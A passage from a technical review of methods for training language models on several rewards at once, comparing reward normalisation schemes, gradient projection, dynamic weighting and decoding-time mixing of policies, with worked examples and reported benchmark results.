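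| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better in every row, though GRPO scored slightly higher on some easier mathematics benchmarks. On AIME, neither method improved on the original model's accuracy. The training mainly shortened answers, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO.

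The programming experiment added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. GRPO and GDPO passed about the same share of tests on Codeforces problems (69.5 and 69.4 percent), but fewer of GDPO's programs failed to run (1.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for GRPO).

Normalisation did not stop the easier reward from dominating. On the 7B model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, the gate described in the previous section, worked much better. The paper's strongest result needed both this gate and GDPO's normalisation. Together they reached 57.7 percent on AIME, above the original model, with 12.3 percent of answers too long. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3 percent, with 29.2 percent too long.

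Other groups have had mixed results. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, found that separate normalisation beat GRPO for image captioning, where the rewards vary continuously. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report about 2 percent higher accuracy on average. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator with GDPO improved prompt following by 10.5 percent and a human preference score by 3.5 percent, while training on either reward alone made the other worse.

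But when He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark, GDPO scored higher with the 1.5B model (33.8 versus 32.6 percent) and lower with the 3B model (35.6 versus 36.3 percent). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, tried a similar scheme on a search agent with five correlated rewards, and none of four versions beat a gated sum. Verma's evidence is weak because some runs crashed or ran out of memory.

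The worst result is in *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026). In its mathematics experiments, GDPO cut the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 25.8 to 13.4 percent, and that of an 8-billion-parameter one from 33.3 to 14.7, although nearly every answer met the length limit. Separate normalisation probably didn't cause the drop, because a variant that also normalised each reward but, by the paper's description, left out the rescaling across the batch scored 38.8 and 45.4, close to the 39.0 and 46.3 of a plain sum. The cause may be the batch step or how they ran it. But Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without that step, so a developer should test both versions.

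### When equal influence is the wrong aim

Dividing by each group's standard deviation discards information that the developer may want. Jiang and colleagues show that the effect of one extra point of a reward is proportional to the reward's weight divided by its standard deviation in the group. The number of points of one reward needed to offset a point of another therefore changes with every prompt, whatever weights the developer chose.

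Suppose a developer has set the weights so that a point of safety and a point of helpfulness matter equally. On a question about medication, the sampled responses have a standard deviation of 2 points in safety and 0.5 in helpfulness. Normalising each reward separately makes one point of helpfulness count as much as four points of safety, on the kind of prompt where safety differs most. Separate normalisation makes sense when the units are arbitrary, but it undoes any deliberate calibration between them.

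A related problem arises when a reward hardly varies. Every response to a request for a soup recipe may be safe, for example, and the safety scores may differ only by noise. In an example from He and colleagues, random differences of ±0.05 in an almost constant reward become advantages of ±1.41, nearly as large as the ±1.73 that a real difference in another reward produces, and this is enough to reverse the order of two responses.

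Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation to guard against this. It works when the scores are identical, but in this example the standard deviation is 0.035, so a constant of 0.0001 would change almost nothing. The constant would have to be about 0.035 to halve the noise.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model. When Liu and colleagues made the same change to GRPO on tool calling, the model never learned the format, scoring 0 percent. The difference may come from the type of reward. Scores from a learned reward model contain noise that division can magnify, while a rule that checks format gives exact zeros and ones.

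Even an exact reward can have too much influence once the model has nearly mastered what it rewards. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses are correct, 15 are well formatted, and the badly formatted one is correct. That response gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a total of −2.87. The wrong but well-formatted responses get only −0.74 each, so training pushes hardest against a correct answer with a formatting slip.

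In August 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, proposed reducing the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum:

new weight = w · (1 − s)ᵞ

Here s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how strongly the weight is reduced. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO. If the averages in the example hold for the whole batch, at γ = 0.75 the weight on format falls to 0.13 and the weight on correctness to 0.59. The correct but badly formatted response now gets +0.11, and the wrong ones get −0.56. Wang, Chen and colleagues derive the value of γ at which such a change of sign occurs, which is 0.65 in this example.

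The new method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per configuration. In a further experiment with two or three training runs per method, the average score across four benchmarks was 49.9 percent for the new method, 42.6 percent for GDPO, and 47.8 percent for the original model.

Part of that gain came from allowing longer answers, which averaged 856 tokens against GDPO's 487. The method of He and colleagues, which weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, is a fairer comparison because its answers were about as long. It scored 47.4 percent at 855 tokens. The 2.5-point advantage in this comparison is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, which was about two points for each method, so part of it could be chance.

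The formula needs a known minimum and maximum reward. A Bradley–Terry model's scores have no maximum, so the developer would have to convert them to a bounded scale before applying the formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it only on rule-based rewards from 0 to 1.

The method also assumes that a nearly satisfied reward matters less, which is dangerous for safety. If responses average 0.98 for safety, the weight on safety falls to about 5 percent of its original value at γ = 0.75, even though the remaining failures may be the ones the developer most wants to remove. In the programming experiment, this reduction in weight somewhat worsened performance on the reward for running without errors. On one benchmark, the share of faulty programs rose from 8.5 to 9.9 percent.

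Jiang and colleagues instead multiply each separate advantage by that reward's standard deviation. This cancels the division by that standard deviation, so the responses within each group rank in the same order as under the plain weighted sum, and only the size of the update changes. The method avoids inflating a nearly constant reward, but a reward on a large scale dominates again.

### Transforming the scores before adding them

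A fixed conversion avoids much of this trouble. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, then uses them to rescale that reward throughout the run and clips extreme values. This addresses the mismatch in units that made equal weights act as 5 to 1. Unlike GDPO, it keeps small differences small, so the safety scores of soup recipes stay close together.

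The developer should measure the spread of scores within each prompt, because differences in level between prompts are arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry model. The estimates are based on the original model's responses, so they may become outdated as the policy changes. For learned reward models, a fixed conversion with deliberately chosen weights still looks like a better default than normalising within every group.

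Centring means subtracting a reference score for the same prompt, such as the score of a standard refusal. This supplies the missing zero point. It doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt, but it is useful before a nonlinear transformation.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combine it with the logarithm of the sigmoid function:

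u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

A response counts as good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the response and the reference. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed scores, log σ(r − r_ref), so adding them rewards responses that are likely to be good on both.

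Scoring responses by their chance of being good on every value helps stop a high score on one value from offsetting a low score on another. Suppose response A beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each of two values, while response B beats it 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Each response's raw scores add up to 4.39, so the two tie. But the chance of being good on both values is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so training at β = 1 favours A by a factor of 1.8.

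The transformation also reduces the incentive to pursue very high scores, where reward models are often least reliable. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the response about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed score.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of the raw scores, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The lead was largest where the policies had moved furthest and the one trained on the raw sum was exploiting errors in the reward models. In a test on helpfulness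 only, centring by itself changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid without centring made the results worse.

The choice of reference takes over the role of the weights, because a reward matters little once responses comfortably exceed its reference. The combined training used the median or the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference. But the transformation doesn't correct for noisy labels. With the agreement rates from the start of this section, the cleaner reward still has about three times the influence of the noisier one when a response is better than the reference, and about seven times when it is worse.

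### Merging the reward models themselves

Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into a single scorer. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced WARM (weight averaged reward models) in 2024 to do this for models trained on the same preference. They fine-tuned the reward models from one pretrained model, using different training settings for each. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model.

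Averaging helps here because all the models estimate the same thing, so disagreement between them is a sign of error, which averaging reduces. If four models score a response for helpfulness and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging does not remove errors that all four share, such as a bias toward long answers. Averaging the models' weights has a similar effect to averaging their scores when the weights are close together, and it requires running only one model.

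None of this reasoning applies to reward models trained on different values. If a helpfulness model gives a response +4 and a safety model gives it −4, averaging the scores to 0 trades helpfulness against safety one to one and doesn't produce a better estimate of anything. Merging the two models' weights builds in that trade-off, along with any mismatch in their scales, and the developer can no longer apply a veto, normalise the scores separately or see which value a response fails. It is safer to keep the models separate and combine their scores.

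Merging can also give a reward model knowledge without adding a new value. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a general reward model with language models fine-tuned for mathematics or code, all built on Llama 2 7B. They gave the specialist language model a weight of 0.35 and kept the reward model's final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score.

Merging in one of the mathematics models raised accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, from 68.2 to 85.2 percent. Accuracy on safety fell from 44.6 to 43.8 percent. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 35.3 to 40.5 percent. When it picked among programs, merging in the code model left the share of correct picks at 17.2 percent.

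The method requires a small set of labelled examples to choose the merging weight. Lin and colleagues did not train any policy with the merged models. They found that merging changes the scale of the scores. As they increased the share of the mathematics model, the gap in scores between good and bad mathematics answers grew and then shrank, while with the code model the gap for programming answers shrank throughout. A developer who uses merging to improve one reward model in a weighted sum therefore has to measure the spread of its scores again and reset its weight.

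## Training one model on several rewards at once

Even when rewards are on a common scale, raising them can require different changes to the policy's weights. For each reward i, training computes a gradient gᵢ, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. A small change d to the weights changes the average of reward i by roughly the inner product gᵢ · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradients of two rewards conflict when g₁ · g₂ is negative, because a small step along either gradient then lowers the other reward.

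### Opposing gradients and unequal ones

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient for helpfulness is (4, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−1, 1), so their inner product is −4. The table shows three ways to combine the gradients, with the approximate change in each reward per unit of step size.

| Rule | Step | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Project both gradients | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
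| Project helpfulness only | (1, 3) | +4 | +2 |

The plain sum lowers safety because the helpfulness gradient is much longer. Projection removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

This turns the helpfulness gradient into (2, 2) and the safety gradient into (0, 1), and a step along their sum raises both rewards. Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced this method, called PCGrad, in 2020. A developer who puts safety first can leave the safety gradient unchanged and project only the helpfulness gradient.

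If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, such as (4, 0) and (−1, 0), projection reduces both to zero, and no small step raises both rewards. Even when projection works, it guarantees improvement only for small steps along the computed direction. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the change to each weight separately, which can change the step's direction so that it again raises one reward while lowering the other.

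Projection also leaves gradients unchanged when their inner product is positive, even if one is much longer than the other. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (9, 0) and the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The method adds them and gets (9.6, 0.8), which is less than five degrees from the helpfulness gradient. Training improves safety where it overlaps with helpfulness, but makes little progress on anything that would improve safety alone.

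This second problem may be more common. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for helpfulness and safety and measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. When they simply added the gradients, the similarity averaged between 0.52 and 0.69 in each third of training, and they recorded no conflicts. The training prompts were general instructions, so dangerous requests might give a different result.

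Rewards for separate tasks may interfere even less. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code. With reinforcement learning, the weight changes for different tasks had cosine similarities of around 0.00001. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, the similarities were 0.1 or more in magnitude, and some changes pointed in opposite directions.

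Training on the four tasks one after another showed the same contrast. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 25 percent relative to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 23 percent. This is partly because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of responses, which cancels any gradient direction that all the responses share. The experiments used adapters on one small model, so the contrast may be weaker elsewhere.

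### Evening out the gradients

ORPG (objective-wise reconciled policy gradient) computes a separate gradient for each reward and handles both problems. When the gradients conflict, it uses projection. When they agree, it partly evens out their lengths:

1. It replaces each gradient's length with its square root, so lengths of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1.
2. It adds the resized gradients and rescales the result to the length of the plain sum.
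3. It mixes this vector with the plain sum, giving it a share of 0.25 times the cosine similarity, and rescales again.

The method assumes that the ratio of the lengths contains some useful information but exaggerates how much each reward should count. Fang and colleagues compared versions of it with GRPO and GDPO, using three training runs each. They averaged the scores over three sets of prompts.

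| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Sum of separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| With projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| With length matching only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| With both (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all the gain in helpfulness came from length matching. No conflicts occurred in the runs with projection alone, so they were effectively the same as training on the plain sum, and their small advantage over it is due to chance. With the full method, conflicts occurred in 19 percent of updates in the last third of training. By then both rewards were higher than they ever were with the plain sum, so conflicts may become more common once the easy improvements have been made.

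The size of the gain warrants caution for two reasons. In the example with lengths 9 and 1, the default settings turn the step by only about one degree, which is a small change to have such a large effect. The scores are also oddly uniform. On one of the safety datasets, the harmlessness scores of the three ORPG runs had a standard deviation of 0.0002, compared with 0.004 for repeated evaluations of the untrained model. The trained models may have converged on a narrow style that the reward models score highly. The ORPG evaluation can't rule this out because it used the same reward models as the training.

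On mathematics, ORPG reached 66.7 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 for the starting model and 60.7 for GRPO, and its answers were 19 percent shorter than the starting model's. A plain sum of the separate gradients reached 66.0 percent, so most of the advantage over GRPO probably came from how the separate objectives were built. They compared lengths only among correct answers, much like the gate on correctness that worked well in earlier experiments.

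*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent (MGDA), which uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as its step. In the conflict example this is (0.15, 0.77), which raises both rewards by the same amount, 0.62. But when the gradients are (9, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the shortest average is the safety gradient, so the algorithm gives the helpfulness gradient no weight. A reward that training has nearly maximised often has a short gradient and can determine the step in this way.

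The GAPO method divides each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest average. Each reward then improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient, on the assumption that a longer gradient means there is more left to learn. A variant divides by the squared length instead. GAPO was used to train Mistral-7B, and the table gives results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts.

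| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a constraint with a learned weight. It barely improved harmlessness, probably because the starting model already almost met the constraint. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

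The table omits the obvious alternative, a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared that sum with a simpler variant, which scales the gradients to equal length and adds them using the developer's weights. The variant generally beat the weighted sum at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Since the variant doesn't try to remove conflicts, this is further evidence for equalizing gradient lengths. All of this evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

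### Conflicting preferences without reward models

Developers can also train on preference pairs directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to favour the preferred response y⁺ over the rejected one y⁻, relative to the reference policy:

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

With two values there are two such losses, and their gradients can conflict just as reward gradients do. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes RACO for this case. RACO starts from the weighted average of the gradients and adds a correction chosen to help whichever value would improve least. The developer limits the correction's length to a fraction c of the average's length. RACO also caps each value's coefficient in the correction at the developer's weight for that value, because without the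 cap the correction sometimes favoured the less important value too strongly.

The method assumes that some step near the weighted average is good for both values, but it doesn't guarantee that both improve. In the first example, with equal weights and c = 0.4, safety still falls by 0.11 per unit of step size, compared with 1 without the correction.

Some preference pairs cannot improve a model on both values at once. In one experiment, the two values were the quality and the brevity of summaries of Reddit posts, and the shorter summary in each pair was always labeled as better on brevity. In 60 percent of the 92,858 pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one. The gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions on such a pair, so any joint improvement must come from the other pairs. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, the weighted loss on a conflicting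 pair is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the higher-quality summary is 0.8.

With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO nevertheless improved both quality and brevity over the whole dataset, while an ordinary weighted sum of DPO losses and a competing method called AMoPO improved only quality. This was true for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test measured how strongly each model favoured the right summary in held-out pairs, not whether it wrote better summaries.

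On safety, Chen, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge written responses, comparing RACO with both alternatives on four models of about 4 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53 to 77 percent. At equal weights it won five of eight, with rates from 47 to 71 percent. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts with ties counted as half, and on so few prompts a win rate between about 40 and 60 percent is hard to tell from a draw. The researchers chose c separately for each type of model, from 0.4 to 0.8, so a developer should expect to tune it.

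### Weights that change during training

The developer can instead change the weights on the rewards during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this and tests them, mainly on Qwen3-8B, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems.

The simpler method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint reaches a combination of scores that no earlier checkpoint matched. With GRPO, the factor should have almost no effect because the normalisation cancels it. In one comparison, accuracy still rose from 83.2 to 85.0 percent and the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens, so differences of that size probably arise by chance.

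The other method updates the weights from the gradients, using a constant k to set the speed:

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(k · gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + …))

A reward gains weight if its gradient is long or points the same way as the others, on the assumption that the model has more to learn from that reward or that improving it helps the rest. When rewards conflict, this can take weight from the one that is already getting worse. With gradients of (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, the inner products with the summed gradient are 12 and −2. At k = 0.1, a single update changes equal weights to 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.20 for safety.

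The weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which takes longer to learn. With GRPO, the method reached 83.6 percent accuracy with answers of 650 tokens on average. Three runs with fixed weights reached 83.0 to 83.6 percent with 831 to 861 tokens. But all of these runs appear to have used a decaying learning rate and almost no clipping. With a constant learning rate and normal clipping, one fixed-weight run matched the method, reaching 83.7 percent with 650 tokens.

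Gains were larger with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, where accuracy rose from 76.4 to 80.2 percent. However, Lu and colleagues found that REINFORCE runs with identical settings varied greatly when the learning rate was constant. For those experiments, they trained each configuration three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), a method by He and colleagues, weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean and needs no separate gradients. It assumes that a reward with little spread in the current batch has been learned, but scores also have little spread when all the responses are equally bad. Scores of 2 ± 0.1 out of 10 give the same ratio as scores of 8 ± 0.4, so SAW treats a reward on which the model is stuck like one it has nearly mastered. The ratio also changes if a constant is added to every score, which makes the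 method awkward for Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores are defined only up to an additive constant.

On tool calling, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy only slightly, by about 1 percentage point on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.1 on the 3-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, which doesn't measure how much accuracy varies between training runs. On summaries, which a language model graded out of 20, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8.

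SAW's clearest advantage is speed. It lengthened each training step by less than 3 percent, while the gradient-based weighting of Lu and colleagues lengthened it by 159 to 189 percent with similar results. Gradient-based methods also need more memory, since each reward's gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. GAPO therefore uses only the last layer's gradients, and Lu and colleagues use only the middle layers', so either method could miss a conflict elsewhere in the network.

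### Telling a real conflict from a badly tuned run

Lu and colleagues consistently found that shortening answers lowered accuracy on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their methods adjusted the weights but helped little. They suspect that pretraining had already brought these models close to their best performance, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn both goals.

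A model can learn to give short answers and stay accurate, as Qwen3-8B did. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of weighting these three rewards and also found that the result depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while brevity and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, this happened only with the fixed weighted sum. Among models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell on all but Qwen3-8B.

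When one reward falls, a developer should first check that training on that reward alone raises it. If it doesn't, the problem is the reward or the training settings. The developer should next use the earlier search to look for sampled responses that satisfy both rewards, which can take many samples. If 2 percent of responses are both short and correct, eight samples have only a 15 percent chance of including one, while 64 samples have a 73 percent chance. If such responses exist, training can reinforce them, so a failure is probably due to the reward weights or training settings.

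If the model never produces short, correct answers, more tuning is unlikely to help. The developer can then try a stronger model or first fine-tune on examples of such answers. If people can't write a satisfactory response either, the problem is a value conflict.

Lu and Jiang also derive a test that works during training and needs no gradients. For a small update, each reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the total score, measured across responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. Suppose 20 percent of responses are correct, half are short, and none are both. Accuracy then has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of −0.10 with brevity. With equal weights, its covariance with the total is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06, so accuracy should rise. If brevity counts double, the covariance is 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, so accuracy should fall. Because the weights cause this drop, the developer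 can correct them before it shows up in evaluations.

The test predicts only the next update, and the sign can change as the policy changes. Lu and Jiang built a method that raises a reward's weight whenever this covariance gets too low. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method raised final accuracy from 35.8 to 43.5 percent, but accuracy still ended 10 points below its peak, so weighting was only part of the problem.

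The most reliable check, which also takes the most compute, is to train with several reward weights, learning rates and random seeds, then plot the two scores of every run. If one run beats another on both scores by more than the variation between seeds, the worse run was badly tuned. If, among the best runs, one score rises only as the other falls, the trade-off is probably real for that model and training method.

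### What a change of weights costs

Gradient-based joint training typically produces a single trade-off between the rewards per run, according to *SURF* (2026). To map the range of trade-offs, Chen, Li and colleagues trained with five reward weightings for each model, and Li, Zhang and colleagues used four.

These runs take a lot of computing time even for small models. Fang and colleagues report 175 GPU-hours for one mathematics run with a 4-billion-parameter model, and Lu and colleagues' runs averaged 14 to 24 hours on eight GPUs. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, 36 combinations give every reward some weight. At 175 GPU-hours each, trying them all would take 6,300 GPU-hours, not counting repeats to measure chance variation.

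Some methods reduce the amount of training needed by training a single policy that takes the reward weights as part of its input, so users can change them later. Adding or replacing a reward still requires more training, and the developer then has to check the old rewards again as well as the new one.

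## Combining separately trained models at their outputs

A developer who trains a separate policy for each reward can wait until the model is in use to choose how to weight the rewards. A fixed rule combines the policies' probabilities during generation, without changing the policies themselves. Under certain conditions, the rule is exact for complete responses. But language models generate one token at a time, and the same rule can favour the wrong token when applied to single tokens.

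### The product rule

The exact RLHF solution for a reward Rₖ is a policy πₖ proportional to π₀ · exp(Rₖ/β). Dividing by the reference policy leaves only the reward:

πₖ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ∝ exp(Rₖ(x, y)/β)

Training on R₁ + R₂ would produce a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(R₁/β) · exp(R₂/β). Replacing each exponential with the ratio above gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · π₂(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

With K rewards, the rule multiplies the K policies and divides by π₀ to the power K − 1. If the rewards have weights, the rule raises each policy to the power of its weight, and π₀ to the power of one minus the sum of the weights. When the weights add up to one, π₀ drops out, which for two policies leaves the mixture π₁ᵃ · π₂¹⁻ᵃ.

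Dividing by the reference policy matters because both policies already include its probabilities as a factor. Suppose the reference policy makes one response ten times as likely as another, and both reward models give the two responses equal scores. The combined policy should keep the ratio of 10 to 1, but multiplying the two policies without dividing makes it 100 to 1.

Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy. The first reward scores them 2, 0 and 1, the second scores them 0, 2 and 1, and β = 1.

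| Response | Total reward | First policy | Second policy | Product rule | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.333 | 0.378 |
| Second | 2 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.333 | 0.378 |
| Compromise | 2 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.245 |

All three have the same total, so training on the sum would leave them equally likely, and the product rule also makes them equally likely. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to picking one of the two policies at random for each response, and it gives the compromise a probability of 0.245.

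The result holds only if both policies started from the same reference model and trained with the same β. If the first policy used β = 0.1 and the second used 0.2, equal powers give the first policy's reward twice the influence. A developer who knows both values can correct for this by adjusting the powers. Mismatched reward scales distort the mixture in the same way, so mixing policies doesn't by itself solve that problem.

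The rule also assumes that training reached the exact solution. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that imperfect policies lower the combined objective by at most 2eᶜ · L, where L is the largest error in the log-probability of any response and C limits how far the policies are from the reference. With C = 1 and L = 0.1, the reduction is at most about 0.54. But an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens, which raises the bound to 10.9, too loose to be of much use.

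The rule has no basis without a KL penalty or something like it. Shi and colleagues give an example in which each policy puts all its probability on its own favourite response. Of two other responses, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The first is the best choice for the sum of the rewards, but neither policy gives either of these two responses any probability, so no method that uses only the policies can distinguish them. The rule therefore offers no guarantee for policies from the large training runs that omit the penalty.

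### Why the rule fails one token at a time

Suppose a response can begin with token *a* or token *b*, which the reference model finds equally likely. After *a* there are two equally likely endings, which score (4, 0) and (0, 4) on the two rewards. After *b* there is only one ending, which scores (2.5, 2.5). At β = 1, a policy trained on the sum of the rewards would favour *b* over *a* by e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), because the ending after *b* totals 5 and each ending after *a* totals 4.

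Multiplying the next-token probabilities makes *a* about five times as likely as *b*. The first policy assigns *a* a high probability because it would go on to write the ending that scores 4 on the first reward, and the second does so because it would write the other ending. In the exact solution, a token's value is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over the reference model's endings. For *a* this is 3.3 under each reward, so the sum is 6.65, although no ending after *a* totals more than 4. For *b* the sum is 5, which is correct.

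The same thing could happen with an opening such as "Sure". A helpful policy might favour it as the start of full instructions, and a safe policy as the start of an offer of something harmless. The mixture would then open with "Sure", even though the two policies would continue from it in incompatible ways.

The exact rule for a first token s has an extra factor, which sums over every possible ending z:

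π(s) ∝ [π₁(s) · π₂(s) / π₀(s)] · Σ π₁(z|s) · π₂(z|s) / π₀(z|s)

The sum measures how much the policies agree about what comes next. It is 0.071 after *a* and 1 after *b*, which turns the 5 to 1 preference for *a* into the correct preference for *b*. A real model can't compute this sum because there are too many possible endings.

Robotics researchers knew of this problem before it arose in language models. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that adding the values is exact when a task has only one decision, while longer tasks need a calculation that works backward from the end. In standard reinforcement learning, too, the sum of the separate optimal values is an upper bound on the combined optimal value, according to *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

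*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on the error that depends on how much the two policies' later choices diverge. The limit is infinite if each policy always makes a single choice and the two choices differ. Policies that spread their choices over several options should therefore combine better. In the paper's test, a robot arm that had learned to stack Lego blocks hit an obstacle in every trial and succeeded in 30 percent of them. When its stacking policy was combined with one for avoiding the obstacle, the arm succeeded in all ten trials. So the token-by-token rule can work well when the components' plans are compatible.

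Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the failure in text in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions likely under both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next token under either prompt.

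Scores for 200 completions under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and only 0.090 with the token-by-token version. The test used one pair of prompts on an old, small model, so it shows that the gap can be large but not how large it usually is.

Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, approximates the missing factor by writing several responses at once:

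1. The program starts a number of partial responses, ten in most of the experiments.
2. It extends each one with a token drawn from the product of the next-token probabilities.
3. It lowers the weight of a partial response when the models disagree about the next token.
4. When the weights become too uneven, it copies the heavier partial responses and drops the lighter ones.

In the example with *a* and *b*, about 84 percent of partial responses start with *a*. After *a*, the policies' predictions for the next token conflict, so the weight of each of those responses falls to 0.071. This raises *b*'s share of the total weight from 16 to 73 percent, which is the exact answer. But with only ten partial responses, there is a 17 percent chance that none starts with *b*, and reweighting can't recover *b* in that case.

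Chan and colleagues also compared ways of combining models on tasks such as writing database queries and solving mathematics problems. Averaging the models' probabilities can't beat the better model, because the expected accuracy of the average is the average of the two accuracies. Multiplying the probabilities can beat it if the models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.5, but one gives two wrong answers 0.4 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The equally weighted product raises the right answer to 0.56. If both models favoured the same wrong answer, multiplying would not help.

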